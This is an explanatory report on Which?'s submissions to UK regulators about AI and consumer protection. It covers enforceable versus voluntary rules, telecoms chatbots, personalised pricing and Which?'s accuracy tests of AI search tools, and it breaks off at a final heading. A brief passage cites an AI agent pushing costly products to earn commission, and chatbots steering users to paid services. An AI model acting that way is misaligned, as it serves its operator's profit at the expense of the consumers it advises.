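# Which? submissions to UK government and regulators on AI and consumer protection

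## Which?, the UK's approach to AI regulation, and the record of submissions

Which? is a British consumer organisation that tests products, publishes buying advice and lobbies for changes to the law. "Which?" is the business name of the Consumers' Association, a registered charity. In a response to the government on trials of AI products, Which? (2025) described itself as "the UK's consumer champion" and a not-for-profit body. It cannot make rules or fine anyone, but since about 2022 it has sent ministers, parliamentary committees and regulators a series of written submissions on artificial intelligence.

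Much of that argument is about whether a government should rely on enforceable protection or voluntary principles. Enforceable protection gives firms duties, or consumers rights, that a regulator or court can compel firms to honour. Voluntary principles are standards that the government urges firms to follow, with no penalty for ignoring the standards themselves.

### What a consultation response can do

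In a public consultation, a department or regulator publishes written questions before it decides on a policy, and anyone may answer. Which? lists its answers on its *About us* page as "policy submissions", along with its evidence to inquiries. It calls short statements of its positions "policy articles".

A good consultation response gives evidence to the officials who draft the rules and shows where a proposal would fail the people it should protect, but the officials may not act on it. In October 2022 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked for views on AI in finance. A year later they summarised the replies in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which they said contained no policy proposals and no signal of how they might design future rules. Each response is also one of many. The government's 2023 consultation on AI regulation drew 409 responses, according to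 DSIT's *AI regulation* (2023), the official page on its outcome, and officials spoke to another 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings. If a later policy matches something Which? asked for, that alone is weak evidence that Which? caused it.

Evidence to a parliamentary committee goes through an extra stage, because the committee publishes a report and the government is supposed to answer it. The government does not have to agree with the report, and its reply can be late. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on AI on 14 September 2026 and gave ministers until 14 November to reply. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the reply had still not appeared.

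Which? can also make a super-complaint, which is stronger than an ordinary submission. It is a formal complaint about a whole market, and only designated consumer bodies can bring one. None of Which?'s submissions on AI is a super-complaint, but it made one to the Financial Conduct Authority in September 2025 about home and travel insurance. The regulator accepted it and opened five investigations, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Which? on consumer finance oral evidence follow-up* (2026), a third-party summary of a letter from Which? to MPs.

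### Existing regulators, existing law

The UK has no general AI statute and no AI regulator. A firm that uses AI answers to whichever regulators already cover its trade and its conduct. Four of them matter most to consumers, and a fifth body links the four:

- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law and general consumer protection law across the economy.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. Its Consumer Duty requires them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, an example of outcomes-based regulation: binding rules that state the result consumers must get and leave the method to the firm.
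- Ofcom regulates communications, and telecoms providers must meet its General Conditions.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.
- The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is where these four coordinate. It is not a legal entity of its own, as the DRCF's *Call for Input* (2026) makes clear, and anything sent to it counts as sent to each of the four.

A phone company's customer service chatbot can fall under several sets of rules. Consumer law applies if it gives a customer false information about a contract, the ICO is responsible if it misuses personal data, and Ofcom's conditions on complaints apply if the customer cannot get past it to complain. When Ofcom asked about AI in telecoms, Which? (2026) applied the existing conditions on transparency, complaints and vulnerable customers to chatbots. Rules overlap in finance too. Which? (2026) told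 the FCA that the minimum requirements for firms using AI come from data protection law, which the ICO oversees, and consumer protection law, which the CMA and the FCA oversee in their respective areas.

Under this arrangement, some binding law covers a new AI product from its first day on sale, without the need for new legislation. But those laws were not written with AI in mind, and harms can fall between regulators' remits. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. The DRCF does little to address that criticism because it covers only four regulators.

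### The 2023 white paper

The present approach took shape in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy proposals) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023. DSIT itself described the existing law as a "complex patchwork" and reported complaints from industry that the lack of cross-cutting rules was undermining business and consumer confidence. Its answer was five principles, which existing regulators would apply in their own sectors:

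- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people can know when and how a system is at work
- fairness
- accountability and governance, so that somebody is clearly responsible for a system
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy such as a refund or compensation

DSIT wanted regulators to focus on how AI is used rather than on the technology. Its example was the foundation model, a large model, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many uses. A chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice, so a single rule for the model would work badly.

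The principles began without statutory force because DSIT argued that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. As a result, an AI system that treats a consumer unfairly may breach the fairness principle, but the treatment is unlawful only if it also breaks an existing law.

After an initial period, and when parliamentary time allowed, DSIT expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, meaning to take them into account. It would not legislate if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well enough without the duty. Even if Parliament had passed it, the duty would have bound regulators, not firms, and given customers no new claim against a provider. Ofcom, for example, would have had to weigh fairness when deciding what to do about a provider's chatbot, but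 could still have decided to do nothing.

To coordinate the system, DSIT proposed a set of central functions, initially based inside government. Officials would monitor how well the framework worked, assess AI risks across the economy, look for new technologies and gaps in the rules, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries. They would also support regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. DSIT said explicitly that none of this would create a new AI regulator.

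The consultation ran until 21 June 2023 (Sanchez-Graells, 2023, *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*). It covered the principles, the possible duty and the central functions, as well as who in the supply chain should bear legal responsibility for AI and whether existing routes to redress were adequate. In the white paper's annex, DSIT originally asked whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "adequately ensure transparency". On 4 July 2023, after the deadline, it corrected this to "improve transparency". The corrected wording is far easier to agree with, so a respondent's "yes" means little unless it is clear which version they answered.

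The government published its reply on 6 February 2024. More than two years later, Parliament was still discussing general AI rules as something to come. On 4 June 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden told the House of Lords: "Cross-sectoral regulation will come. The question is simply: when?" (Hansard, 2026).

### The record of submissions

Which?'s earliest pages on AI are undated, so their dates have to be inferred from the consultations they answered. The Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Another respondent, BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, submitted its evidence on 25 November 2022. In the summary of its evidence, Which? welcomed the National AI Strategy of 2021 but did not mention the white paper, so the evidence most likely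 dates from late 2022.

The financial supervisors' discussion paper, the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), appeared on 11 October 2022, and FinTech Alliance's *The FCA and Bank of England joint Discussion Paper on AI* (2023) gave the deadline for responses as 10 February 2023. Which?'s web summary of its response, *Supervisory Authorities’ discussion paper on AI and machine learning*, therefore dates from between those two days. Which?'s *DSIT's "A pro-Innovation approach to AI" White Paper* can likewise be placed between the opening and closing dates of that consultation. Which?'s position statement *The AI Opportunities Action Plan* followed in August 2024.

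The later documents are dated, but two have conflicting dates. The response on the AI Growth Lab, the government's proposed cross-economy sandbox, has 23 December 2025 on its first page and January 2026 on its last. The Ofcom response is dated 10 March 2026, but the author page for Which?'s head of digital and data policy, *Dr Mahlet ("Milly") Zimeta*, lists it under 1 April. Between these two responses, Which? responded to the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance and to the CMA on Google's search services, where AI search tools are part of its argument (Which?, 2026).

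Two more submissions followed in the summer of 2026, both only partly about AI. Which? (2026) answered a consultation by the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), part of the Department for Business and Trade. Most of that response concerns unsafe goods and online marketplaces, but Which? also asked that accountability rules fit smart products and new AI shopping services. Then, on 6 July, it wrote to the Commons Treasury Committee about insurance, including the use of algorithms to set prices. The letter followed up oral evidence rather than answering a consultation.

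| Date | Addressee | Subject | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 (inferred) | Commons Science and Technology Committee | Governance of AI | Summary with recommendations |
| October 2022 to February 2023 (inferred) | Bank of England and FCA | AI and machine learning in finance | Summary with recommendations |
| March to June 2023 (inferred) | DSIT | AI regulation white paper | Short summary; full response offered as a PDF |
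| August 2024 | UK government | AI Opportunities Action Plan | Opening lines; full statement offered as a PDF |
| 23 December 2025 | DSIT | AI Growth Lab | Full text |
| 25 February 2026 | CMA | Google's general search services | Full text |
| 3 March 2026 | FCA | Mills Review | Full text |
| 10 March 2026 | Ofcom | AI and telecoms customers | Full text |
| 23 June 2026 | OPSS | Product safety framework | Full text |
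| 6 July 2026 | Commons Treasury Committee | Insurance, including algorithmic pricing | Third-party summary, linked to the parliamentary record |

The record is least detailed for the years when the government was choosing its general approach to AI regulation. Which?'s web summaries for that period give its position and, at most, a list of recommendations, with little of the reasoning or evidence behind them. The five full texts all date from December 2025 or later and are mostly about narrower questions in particular markets.

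The table has no entry for the CMA's 2023 review of foundation models. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) page gives a deadline of 2 June 2023 for responses but does not list them, so it does not show whether Which? sent one.

The page on the financial supervisors' paper has the wrong standfirst (the short introduction under the headline). That text describes a different consultation, in which the DRCF asked what its 2023–24 workplan should include and Which? suggested AI, smart data, the sharing of data on scams, and cybersecurity. The summary further down the page is correct and is the one to quote. The error is easy to miss because the correct summary also mentions the DRCF, recommending that the supervisors consult it.

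The Action Plan statement is also unusual, because it is titled a "written submission" but Which? files it as a policy article. It came out of discussions that the government held with civil society groups in August 2024, while preparing a plan to spread the use of AI through the economy, and it covers the adoption of AI by firms and consumers. Which? begins by saying that adoption has "immense potential" to transform businesses and to improve consumers' experiences and choices. A sentence beginning "However" follows, about the current pace of adoption, but the web page cuts it off partway through. The page therefore shows that Which? saw benefits in wider adoption and had some reservation about its pace, but not what Which? wanted the government to do.

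### The DRCF's 2026 call for input

On 3 June 2026 the DRCF opened a call for input on consumers and AI, and said it particularly wanted to hear from consumer groups, among others. The first sixteen questions, with answers due by 3 July, dealt with consumers' attitudes, including which risks they will accept in return for lower costs or saved time. The risks it listed included unauthorised purchases by AI agents (systems that take actions such as buying or switching with limited supervision) and collusion between agents that pushes up prices. The DRCF also asked whom consumers expect to hold accountable when AI causes harm, and whether regulators should impose strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that anyone was at fault.

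The DRCF asked twelve more questions about remedies, with answers due by 2 September. It wrote that leaving consumers to manage AI risks alone "may not be efficient", because consent requests and terms and conditions assume an interest and understanding that people may not have. It asked whether outcomes-based rules modelled on the Consumer Duty could protect consumers instead.

These questions closely resemble the ones Which? had been answering all spring. Which? had also replied to the DRCF before, on the 2023–24 workplan and, according to a list of submissions by Which?, on the 2024–25 workplan. No reply from Which? to the 2026 call is public, but it may well have sent one, since the DRCF did not commit in the call to publishing responses. The DRCF said only that responses "may inform" webinars, roundtables and a forum on responsible AI in 2027.

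## Binding rules or voluntary principles

Whether a regulator or court can compel firms to meet a standard is a separate question from how detailed the standard is. A single broad sentence can be law, for example, and firms may be free to ignore a long technical specification. People debating AI regulation often blur the two by using "principles" to mean voluntary standards and "rules" to mean compulsory, detailed ones.

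| | Firms may ignore it | A regulator or court can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | The white paper's five principles, such as fairness | The FCA's Consumer Duty |
| **Detailed** | A technical standard that a firm may choose to adopt, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A fixed deadline, such as the proposed 24 hours for reporting a serious cyber attack |

Which? objects to standards that firms may ignore. It does not object to broad ones, and in finance it prefers them.

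### What Which? asked for

In its evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, Which? recommended enforcing cross-sectoral principles, including transparency and explainability, "on a mandatory, not voluntary basis". It also wanted regulators to make clear to businesses and consumers where to seek redress and who has to provide it. Finally, it asked for a group of AI experts to advise regulators and help keep regulation consistent between sectors. These recommendations come from a web summary that gives little of the reasoning behind them, and it is unclear from the summary whether Which? wanted Parliament to create new duties or regulators to make fuller use of the powers they had.

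Which? probably wrote that evidence before the white paper appeared. Its position in response to the white paper itself is less clear. In a one-paragraph web summary, Which? welcomed the greater choice and personalisation that AI can bring and called it "critical that a robust regulatory approach is in place". A robust approach could mean duties on firms, duties on regulators, or simply better-funded regulators. The summary does not repeat the call for mandatory principles or give a view on the proposed duty to have due regard. The government's record of the consultation is unlikely to clarify Which?'s position, because the government planned to publish respondents and answers "but not linked together", according to the questions reproduced in the Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation PA consultation response* (2023).

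Three years later, Which? explained its view of detailed rules in its published response to the FCA's Mills Review. The FCA had asked about the opportunities and challenges of outcomes-based regulation, and whether existing tools such as the Consumer Duty could manage future risks. Which? answered that a "legislative or rules-based regime could become obsolete" if innovation outpaced the law. It thought the Consumer Duty was more sensible because it tests whether customers get a good outcome, whatever technology the firm uses. It added that this approach could help the FCA keep the burden on each firm proportionate to the harm the firm could do.

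Which? also admitted that broad rules can leave firms unsure what they have to do. It cited complaints from financial firms that they did not know which behaviour the FCA's outcomes-based approach was meant to allow. The firms had complained after the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between them and their customers, decided some cases in favour of consumers.

Which? suggested more frequent guidance as a remedy. The FCA generally has to consult before it changes guidance, but section 138L of the Financial Services and Markets Act exempts urgent changes. Which? asked the FCA to consider whether it could issue urgent guidance once harm had arisen, and whether it could do so repeatedly without undermining its own legitimacy. It did not demand a new power.

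The FCA published the Mills Review's final report on 6 July 2026, and it matches what Which? had said on the main point. *The Mills Review* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the review proposed no AI-specific regulation but expected the Consumer Duty to come under increasing pressure as AI systems become more autonomous. *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the Duty as unchanged, with a publication on good and poor practice due later in the year. That publication would be a form of guidance, but the seven recommendations listed in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* do not include a faster route for issuing guidance.

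Which? should not be credited with the result. The review drew on 140 written submissions, according to PwC's *FCA-commissioned review sets seven-point AI agenda for retail finance* (2026). The FCA's chair also described reliance on the Consumer Duty as the regulator's existing approach.

### The argument, premise by premise

Which?'s summaries and its Mills Review response do not set out the case for binding principles as one chain of reasoning. Pieced together from the committee evidence and the Mills Review response, it runs roughly like this:

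1. AI can harm consumers through bias and opacity. Which? states this in the committee evidence.
2. People cannot challenge what they cannot see. This is inferred from the committee evidence, where Which? asks for both transparency and redress. In 2026 it stated a narrower version: unfairness in highly personalised prices is hard to challenge because customers cannot compare them.
3. Trust in AI, and therefore its uptake, depends on protection. Which? told the FCA that trust "depends on robust and reliable consumer protections". The step from trust to uptake is inferred.
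4. So the principles must bind. Which? states the recommendation, but the "so" is inferred.

The first three premises show that consumers need protection, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because a voluntary standard would also protect consumers if firms kept to it. The argument needs a further premise, that too many firms will fall short unless somebody can compel them, and most of the real disagreement is about this premise.

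Few people deny that AI can harm consumers, though they disagree about how far this supports binding rules. In *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to government's White Paper*, the CMA agreed that AI can scale up the biases in its training data. It added that algorithms may also be more consistent and less biased than people making decisions unaided.

CCIA, a trade association for technology and communications firms, was more optimistic in its *Response to Call for Input*, which answered the DRCF's 2026 questions about remedies. It argued that many AI risks come from errors, which should become less likely as models improve. It said problems may increase at first as more people use a service, then subside as firms and users learn.

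That may well be right about errors, but some harms come from tools that work as their owners intend. Which? gave the FCA the example of an AI agent that promotes expensive products to maximise commission. A more capable model could be better at selling those products.

The CMA also supported the second premise, observing that opaque algorithms make it hard for customers to discipline firms. Where public disclosure could expose confidential information or help people to game a system, it wanted firms to be fully transparent with regulators instead. CCIA thought it unrealistic to expect consumers to understand every part of how a service is produced, and considered some risks better left to "more sophisticated actors", such as the operators of digital platforms. Both organisations doubt that consumers can police AI by themselves, but the CMA would give more of the job to regulators, while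 CCIA would give more of it to companies.

**Trust** is the weakest of the three. CCIA (2026), answering the DRCF's separate questions about consumer attitudes, warned regulators not to draw broad conclusions from the values people say they want AI to uphold, because public understanding of the risks and benefits is still forming. Research for the FCA, reported by International Adviser, found that about a fifth of UK adults (11 million) are likely to use AI that acts autonomously within set goals, even though consumers voiced concerns about trust and control.

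Some people use AI without noticing, so they cannot choose to avoid it. Only 17% of adults can frequently recognise when they are using AI, according to official survey figures cited in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024).

However, Which? cited work by the payments regulator showing that scams can make victims less willing to try new ways of managing their money. Bad experiences may therefore slow uptake later, even if weak protection does not slow it now.

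If people use AI even when they don't trust it, the case for protection still holds, because they are more exposed to harm. But this would weaken the claim that faster adoption offsets the cost of protection, which is probably the claim most likely to appeal to a government that wants growth.

### Would binding principles be too heavy?

The white paper objected to legal requirements that are "rigid and onerous". Which? has largely conceded the point about rigidity, since it also expects detailed rules to go out of date. But a broad duty can still be onerous. When the DRCF asked about rules modelled on the Consumer Duty, CCIA replied that such frameworks are "necessarily burdensome" and that in many contexts they might be disproportionate, or might even backfire by slowing the investment that gives consumers new choices. This objection is hard to weigh because CCIA did not estimate what the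 Consumer Duty has cost financial firms, or what an equivalent would cost in other sectors.

CCIA wanted regulators to check whether existing rules cover a risk before writing new ones, and to deal with new risks sector by sector. It also argued that when someone misuses an AI tool, the liability should fall on that user, because intermediaries that fear being sued will shut down legitimate activity.

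CCIA proposed a principle of "legal continuity", under which anything illegal without an AI agent is also illegal with one. Which? could accept that as a starting point, but the two differ over what to do where existing law leaves a gap.

Heavy rules may also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers. This is a particular concern in AI because the market for foundation models already leans towards a few companies. In its 2024 report the CMA named three risks to competition:

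- Firms that control critical inputs may restrict rivals' access to them.
- Powerful incumbents may distort customers' choice of services.
- Partnerships between major players may entrench their market power.

All three concern companies' conduct rather than the burden of regulation, but expensive compliance could strengthen the same incumbents. This is a good reason to scale duties to the risk a firm poses, but a weaker reason to make them voluntary, since a large firm can gain just as much from ignoring a standard that its smaller rivals follow.

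Which? and CCIA want similar things from guidance but disagree about how quickly regulators should issue it. CCIA asked for clear guidance with worked examples, and complained that regulators sometimes withhold a view and leave firms to risk enforcement later. But it also wanted regulators to consult on guidance and review it carefully, so that the guidance does not go further than the legislation intended. Which? was interested in ways to bypass consultation when consumers are already being harmed. Rushed guidance can be wrong, and firms that had no chance to comment would have a fair grievance. Which? seems to have recognised this difficulty, because it raised a question about the FCA's legitimacy itself.

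### The CMA's foundation model principles

The principles from the CMA's review of foundation models are hard to classify as either voluntary or binding. The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023, proposed the principles that September and confirmed them in April 2024. They cover access to inputs such as data and computing power, diversity of models, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability.

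The CMA urges firms to follow these principles, but breaking one carries no penalty in itself. In the technical report, the CMA "encourage[s] developers" to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, and expects them to keep working on ways to identify AI-generated content.

The same firms, however, already have to obey consumer law, which the CMA enforces. In its reply to the white paper, the CMA gave an example of where this law could apply: a product that uses a language model gives a consumer false or misleading information while they are making an economic decision. The CMA also holds firms responsible for the effects of the AI systems they deploy, so far as these fall within its remit. A company that conceals the limits of its chatbot might therefore both fail the transparency principle and break the law. In such cases, firms can learn in advance from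 the voluntary principle what concerns a regulator with enforcement powers.

The principles have less legal backing further up the supply chain, because consumer law mainly governs how traders treat consumers and does less to make one business inform another. Many companies build their chatbots on a model that another firm developed, and they need to know how the developer trained it and where it tends to fail. Without that information, the CMA wrote, they cannot know "the true scope of risk" when they offer the model to consumers.

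The CMA heard that developers have strong commercial incentives to be open about performance and accuracy, because clients and investors ask about them, but face weaker pressure to be open about their models' weaknesses. It also cited a 2023 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of respondents said their organisations were mitigating inaccuracy, the risk they considered most relevant.

This helps support the premise missing from Which?'s argument, though it consists of testimony and a survey rather than a comparison of firms with and without binding duties. There is also evidence against the premise. In a 2023 Stanford University index, firms scored an average of 85% for making it clear to users that they were dealing with a chatbot. Voluntary disclosure seems to work better when firms have little to lose by it.

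The CMA consulted widely during the review and held a workshop for 45 people from civil society and academia. No submission from Which? is public, so its view of these principles is unknown.

The CMA was content for the white paper's principles to start without statutory force. But it pointed out that without new duties on firms, regulators "cannot directly enforce the principles" and have to rely on whatever existing duties overlap with them. It agreed that a duty to have due regard could make the principles more effective. The academics Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues (2023) were more critical. In *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, they argued that such minimal legislation would not equip regulators to enforce the principles effectively, and that the white paper did too little about regulators' lack of digital capability.

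That second criticism also applies to binding rules. Which? told the FCA that data protection law should "in theory" support trust in AI decisions, but that the ICO's own performance figures showed low confidence among the people whose data is at stake and long delays in dealing with complaints. If a regulator takes too long to enforce a right, consumers may be little better off than under a voluntary principle.

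### The law in late 2026

The government kept its general approach in its February 2024 reply to the white paper consultation. DSIT highlighted its work on advanced AI, including the new AI Safety Institute. One industry response, the Advertising Association's *Comment on the Government's Response to the AI White Paper Consultation*, praised a "steadfast commitment" to pro-innovation regulation. Parliament has not passed the duty to have due regard to the five principles, which still have no statutory force of their own.

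Ministers have left the option of legislation open without committing to it. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with obligations matched to the risks of different systems. In its response, which Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) dates to 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators. On 1 December the Open Rights Group published the joint letter complaining that ministers had not replied, but the letter was written three days before the government's response.

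On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that international agreement on AI safeguards should come before a national AI bill. He hopes for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, and the government has set no timetable for domestic legislation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four guardrails he wants:

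- human control of AI systems
- openness from developers about risks and incidents
- independent checks on developers
- public confidence that AI is a force for good

Other ministers have been less keen on a new law. At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan was talking about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control, not consumer protection. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds then opposed a dedicated AI law because Britain could lose access to advanced models if it acted alone, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026). That objection is stronger against rules for the foreign companies that develop models than against duties on the British banks, shops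 and phone companies that use them.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten binding security rules for essential services and extend them to data centres. In October the government proposed a new clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). These cybersecurity measures would not provide the cross-sectoral consumer principles that Which? asked for in its committee evidence. A customer misled by a company's chatbot still has to rely on existing consumer law.

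## Transparency, fair pricing and real choice

Which? asks repeatedly for transparency, since people cannot challenge unfair treatment they do not notice, but it uses the word for four different things.

| What firms would disclose | Who could use the information | Where Which? asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| That a customer is dealing with AI | The customer, who can then ask for a person | Ofcom response, 2026 (full text) |
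| The data behind AI decisions | Anyone able to check it for errors and bias | Response to the financial supervisors, 2022–23 (web summary) |
| Where and how prices are personalised | Customers, and regulators comparing groups of customers | Response to the financial supervisors, 2022–23 (web summary) |
| How an AI tool makes money | A customer deciding whether to trust its recommendations | Mills Review response, 2026 (full text) |

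In the summary of its response to the financial supervisors, Which? listed four concerns:

- Biased or inaccurate data could lead to wrong decisions on life-changing matters.
- Personalised prices could make some groups pay more without knowing it, or shut them out.
- Without transparency, people could not identify or challenge unfair uses of AI.
- Inconsistent regulation could lead firms to apply the wrong protections.

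It made five recommendations. Financial firms should be open about the data they use in AI, with regular checks for accuracy and bias. Businesses should disclose where and how they use pricing algorithms. Regulators should consult the DRCF to keep guidance consistent, give the FCA enough AI expertise, and make sure the FCA enforces consumer protections when it finds bad practice.

Which? did not specify who should check the data. Someone refused a loan could correct an error in their own record but could not detect bias from it, because bias shows up as a difference between groups. The FCA or an auditor could detect it by comparing thousands of decisions. Openness about data is therefore mostly useful to regulators. Similarly, the CMA's transparency principle for foundation models partly covers what developers tell other businesses.

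### Chatbots in telecoms

Telling customers that they are dealing with AI sounds simple, but it achieves little if they cannot then reach a person. In its response to Ofcom, Which? linked its requests to three of the General Conditions:

- **C2 (transparency):** providers should tell customers when they are dealing with a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots.
- **C4 (complaints):** chatbots should explain clearly how to reach a person, and Ofcom should make sure providers keep several contact channels open.
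- **C5 (vulnerable customers):** providers should design chatbots that people without much digital confidence can use, and describe the steps they take in their vulnerability policies.

Which? did not argue that chatbots are worse than people at solving problems. BT reports that AIMEE, its EE brand's chatbot, handles about 60,000 conversations a week and resolves about 50% of them. Vodafone reports first-time resolution of about 60% for an upgraded version of its chatbot tobi that had not yet launched in the UK. Across all contact channels, first-time resolution in 2024 was 44% for BT and 54% for Vodafone, and most of the customers had phoned.

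The chatbots are six points ahead in both cases, but Which? warned that the figures come from different sources "measuring slightly different things". The chatbot figures come from the companies, and the figures for all channels come from an Ofcom report on customer service. Customers may also take easy questions to a chatbot and phone about hard ones, so a chatbot could have the higher rate without being better at the job. A fair test would randomly assign similar problems to chatbots or people.

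Even if BT's figure is right, AIMEE leaves about 30,000 conversations a week unresolved. In response to the question "what type of broadband do I have?", it asked whether the customer wanted to upgrade or take out a new package. Which? also cited a 2025 report by the market research firm Mintel, in which 82% of consumers preferred a human customer service representative to a chatbot. This is good evidence for continuing to let customers reach a person, but it doesn't measure how well either option solves their problem.

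CCUK, a trade body whose members include network operators and resellers, asked Ofcom to keep regulation "outcomes-focused and technology-neutral". Which? did not propose a new General Condition either, but it wanted Ofcom to publish guidance on AI agents to match the CMA's.

Ofcom published its initial assessment on 25 September 2026. It concluded, in the summary on its *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026) page, that current rules give firms "sufficient certainty to invest and innovate responsibly". It expects new problems with transparency, accountability and meaningful consent, and promised to act quickly if evidence of harm emerges. The summary includes no rule changes and no plan for the guidance Which? wanted.

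Ofcom invited firms to ask for help in understanding how the rules apply to AI. That may prevent some mistakes, but customers cannot hold a provider to advice they have never seen. Certainty for firms is also a poor test of consumer protection, because a provider can understand its duties while its customers still struggle to get past a chatbot.

So far, only about one in twelve UK adults use AI to help manage their telecoms services, according to Ofcom figures reported in *1 in 12 UK adults use AI to help manage their telecoms* (Jackson, 2026).

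### Personalised pricing

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing on the basis of data about them. It can help or hurt customers. To see how it can hurt them, suppose a broadband provider has no costs and two potential customers. Anna would pay up to £40 a month and Ben up to £25. If the provider has to set one price, it does best at £25, which brings in £50. If it can predict the most each will pay, it charges Anna £40 and Ben £25 and makes £65, so Anna pays £15 more for the same service.

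Now suppose Ben can only afford £15. With a single price, the provider earns the most by charging £40 and selling only to Anna, because charging both £15 would bring in £30. With personalised prices, Ben gets broadband for £15 and Anna pays no more than before.

Which? told Ofcom that personalised prices could help customers if they received better-value offers suited to their usage, but that firms might instead use AI to predict how much people are willing to pay and charge them more.

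Which? had seen no evidence of AI-enabled personalised pricing in telecoms. Some providers use machine learning to choose which offers to show people, and prices already vary with location and with discounts for new or departing customers. Which? worried that the Data (Use and Access) Act might embolden providers to go further, because it loosens the rules on automated decisions that do not involve sensitive data. It told the FCA that the extent of price personalisation in insurance is already controversial.

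Disclosure alone would not solve the problem. A notice that a price is personalised would not tell Anna whether she is paying too much, because she could not compare her price with Ben's. Which? raised concerns about this lack of comparison in its Mills Review response. A regulator with access to everyone's prices could make the comparison, which is a strong reason to combine disclosure of personalised pricing with checks on the underlying data.

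### Fluent wrong answers

People who know that advice comes from AI still have to judge whether it is correct. In its Mills Review response, Which? cited research in which laypeople preferred language models' legal advice to lawyers' because it was shorter and simpler. Other research had found significant errors in AI legal advice, which laypeople struggle to spot when the writing is fluent. Which? suggested that the same could happen in finance, and cited its own test of AI tools.

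In September 2025 Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, using a UK location and a clean browser each time. Each subject included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. Which? experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, including warnings to consult a professional, and combined the marks into a score out of 100.

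Which? also surveyed 4,189 UK adults that month. The results, in *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, show that the most popular tool had the second-lowest score.

| Tool | Test score | UK adults who have ever used it to search |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | – |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | – |
| Google Gemini | 69% | 22% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68% | 21% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 47% |
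| Meta AI | 55% | 18% |

Accuracy was only one of the five criteria behind each score, so a score of 71% does not mean that 71% of the answers were right. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so the experts marked 228 answers across all the tools. Which? adjusted the AI Overviews score for the missing answers, but it could not know how Google would have answered the other twelve questions, so the one-point gap between AI Overviews and Gemini means very little.

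Which? did not report how human advisers or ordinary search results would have scored on the same questions, so the test cannot show whether people would get better advice elsewhere. Newer models have also replaced the ones Which? tested.

The two errors that Which? described to the FCA are easier to interpret than the scores. Researchers asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the annual limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the other three chatbots corrected it, including Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score.

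The other question was about claiming a tax refund. ChatGPT and the top scorer, Perplexity, linked to companies that charge high fees for a service the government provides free. Which? told the FCA that this advice "prioritised" the paid services. This is a stronger claim than its original account, in which the links appeared alongside the free service.

Which? separately tested AI tools on money questions and found more errors that an ordinary user would be unlikely to notice. ChatGPT recommended a pensions service that no longer exists, and Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

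In the survey, 47% of people who search with AI trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent, but only 30% thought AI search tools were independent or unbiased to a reasonable or great extent. More than half (55%) regularly asked follow-up questions to improve the results. The most common reason for choosing a tool was that it was free, and quality was not a top reason for choosing any of them.

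Which? said in a press release that 17% of people surveyed rely on AI for financial advice. But according to its fuller account, the 17% includes only AI search users who often or always use AI search instead of a finance professional, as a share of all AI search users. They make up about 9% of all adults.

Which? asked the FCA to add low AI literacy to the factors that make a consumer vulnerable. It cited a government finding that only 17% of UK adults can explain in detail what AI is, though that is a weak measure of whether someone can spot bad advice. It also wanted firms to preserve "positive friction", meaning pauses before a transaction that give people time to reconsider and allow extra security checks. These pauses seem more promising than another warning label because they help even people who have not realised that the advice might be wrong.

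### Disclosure without alternatives

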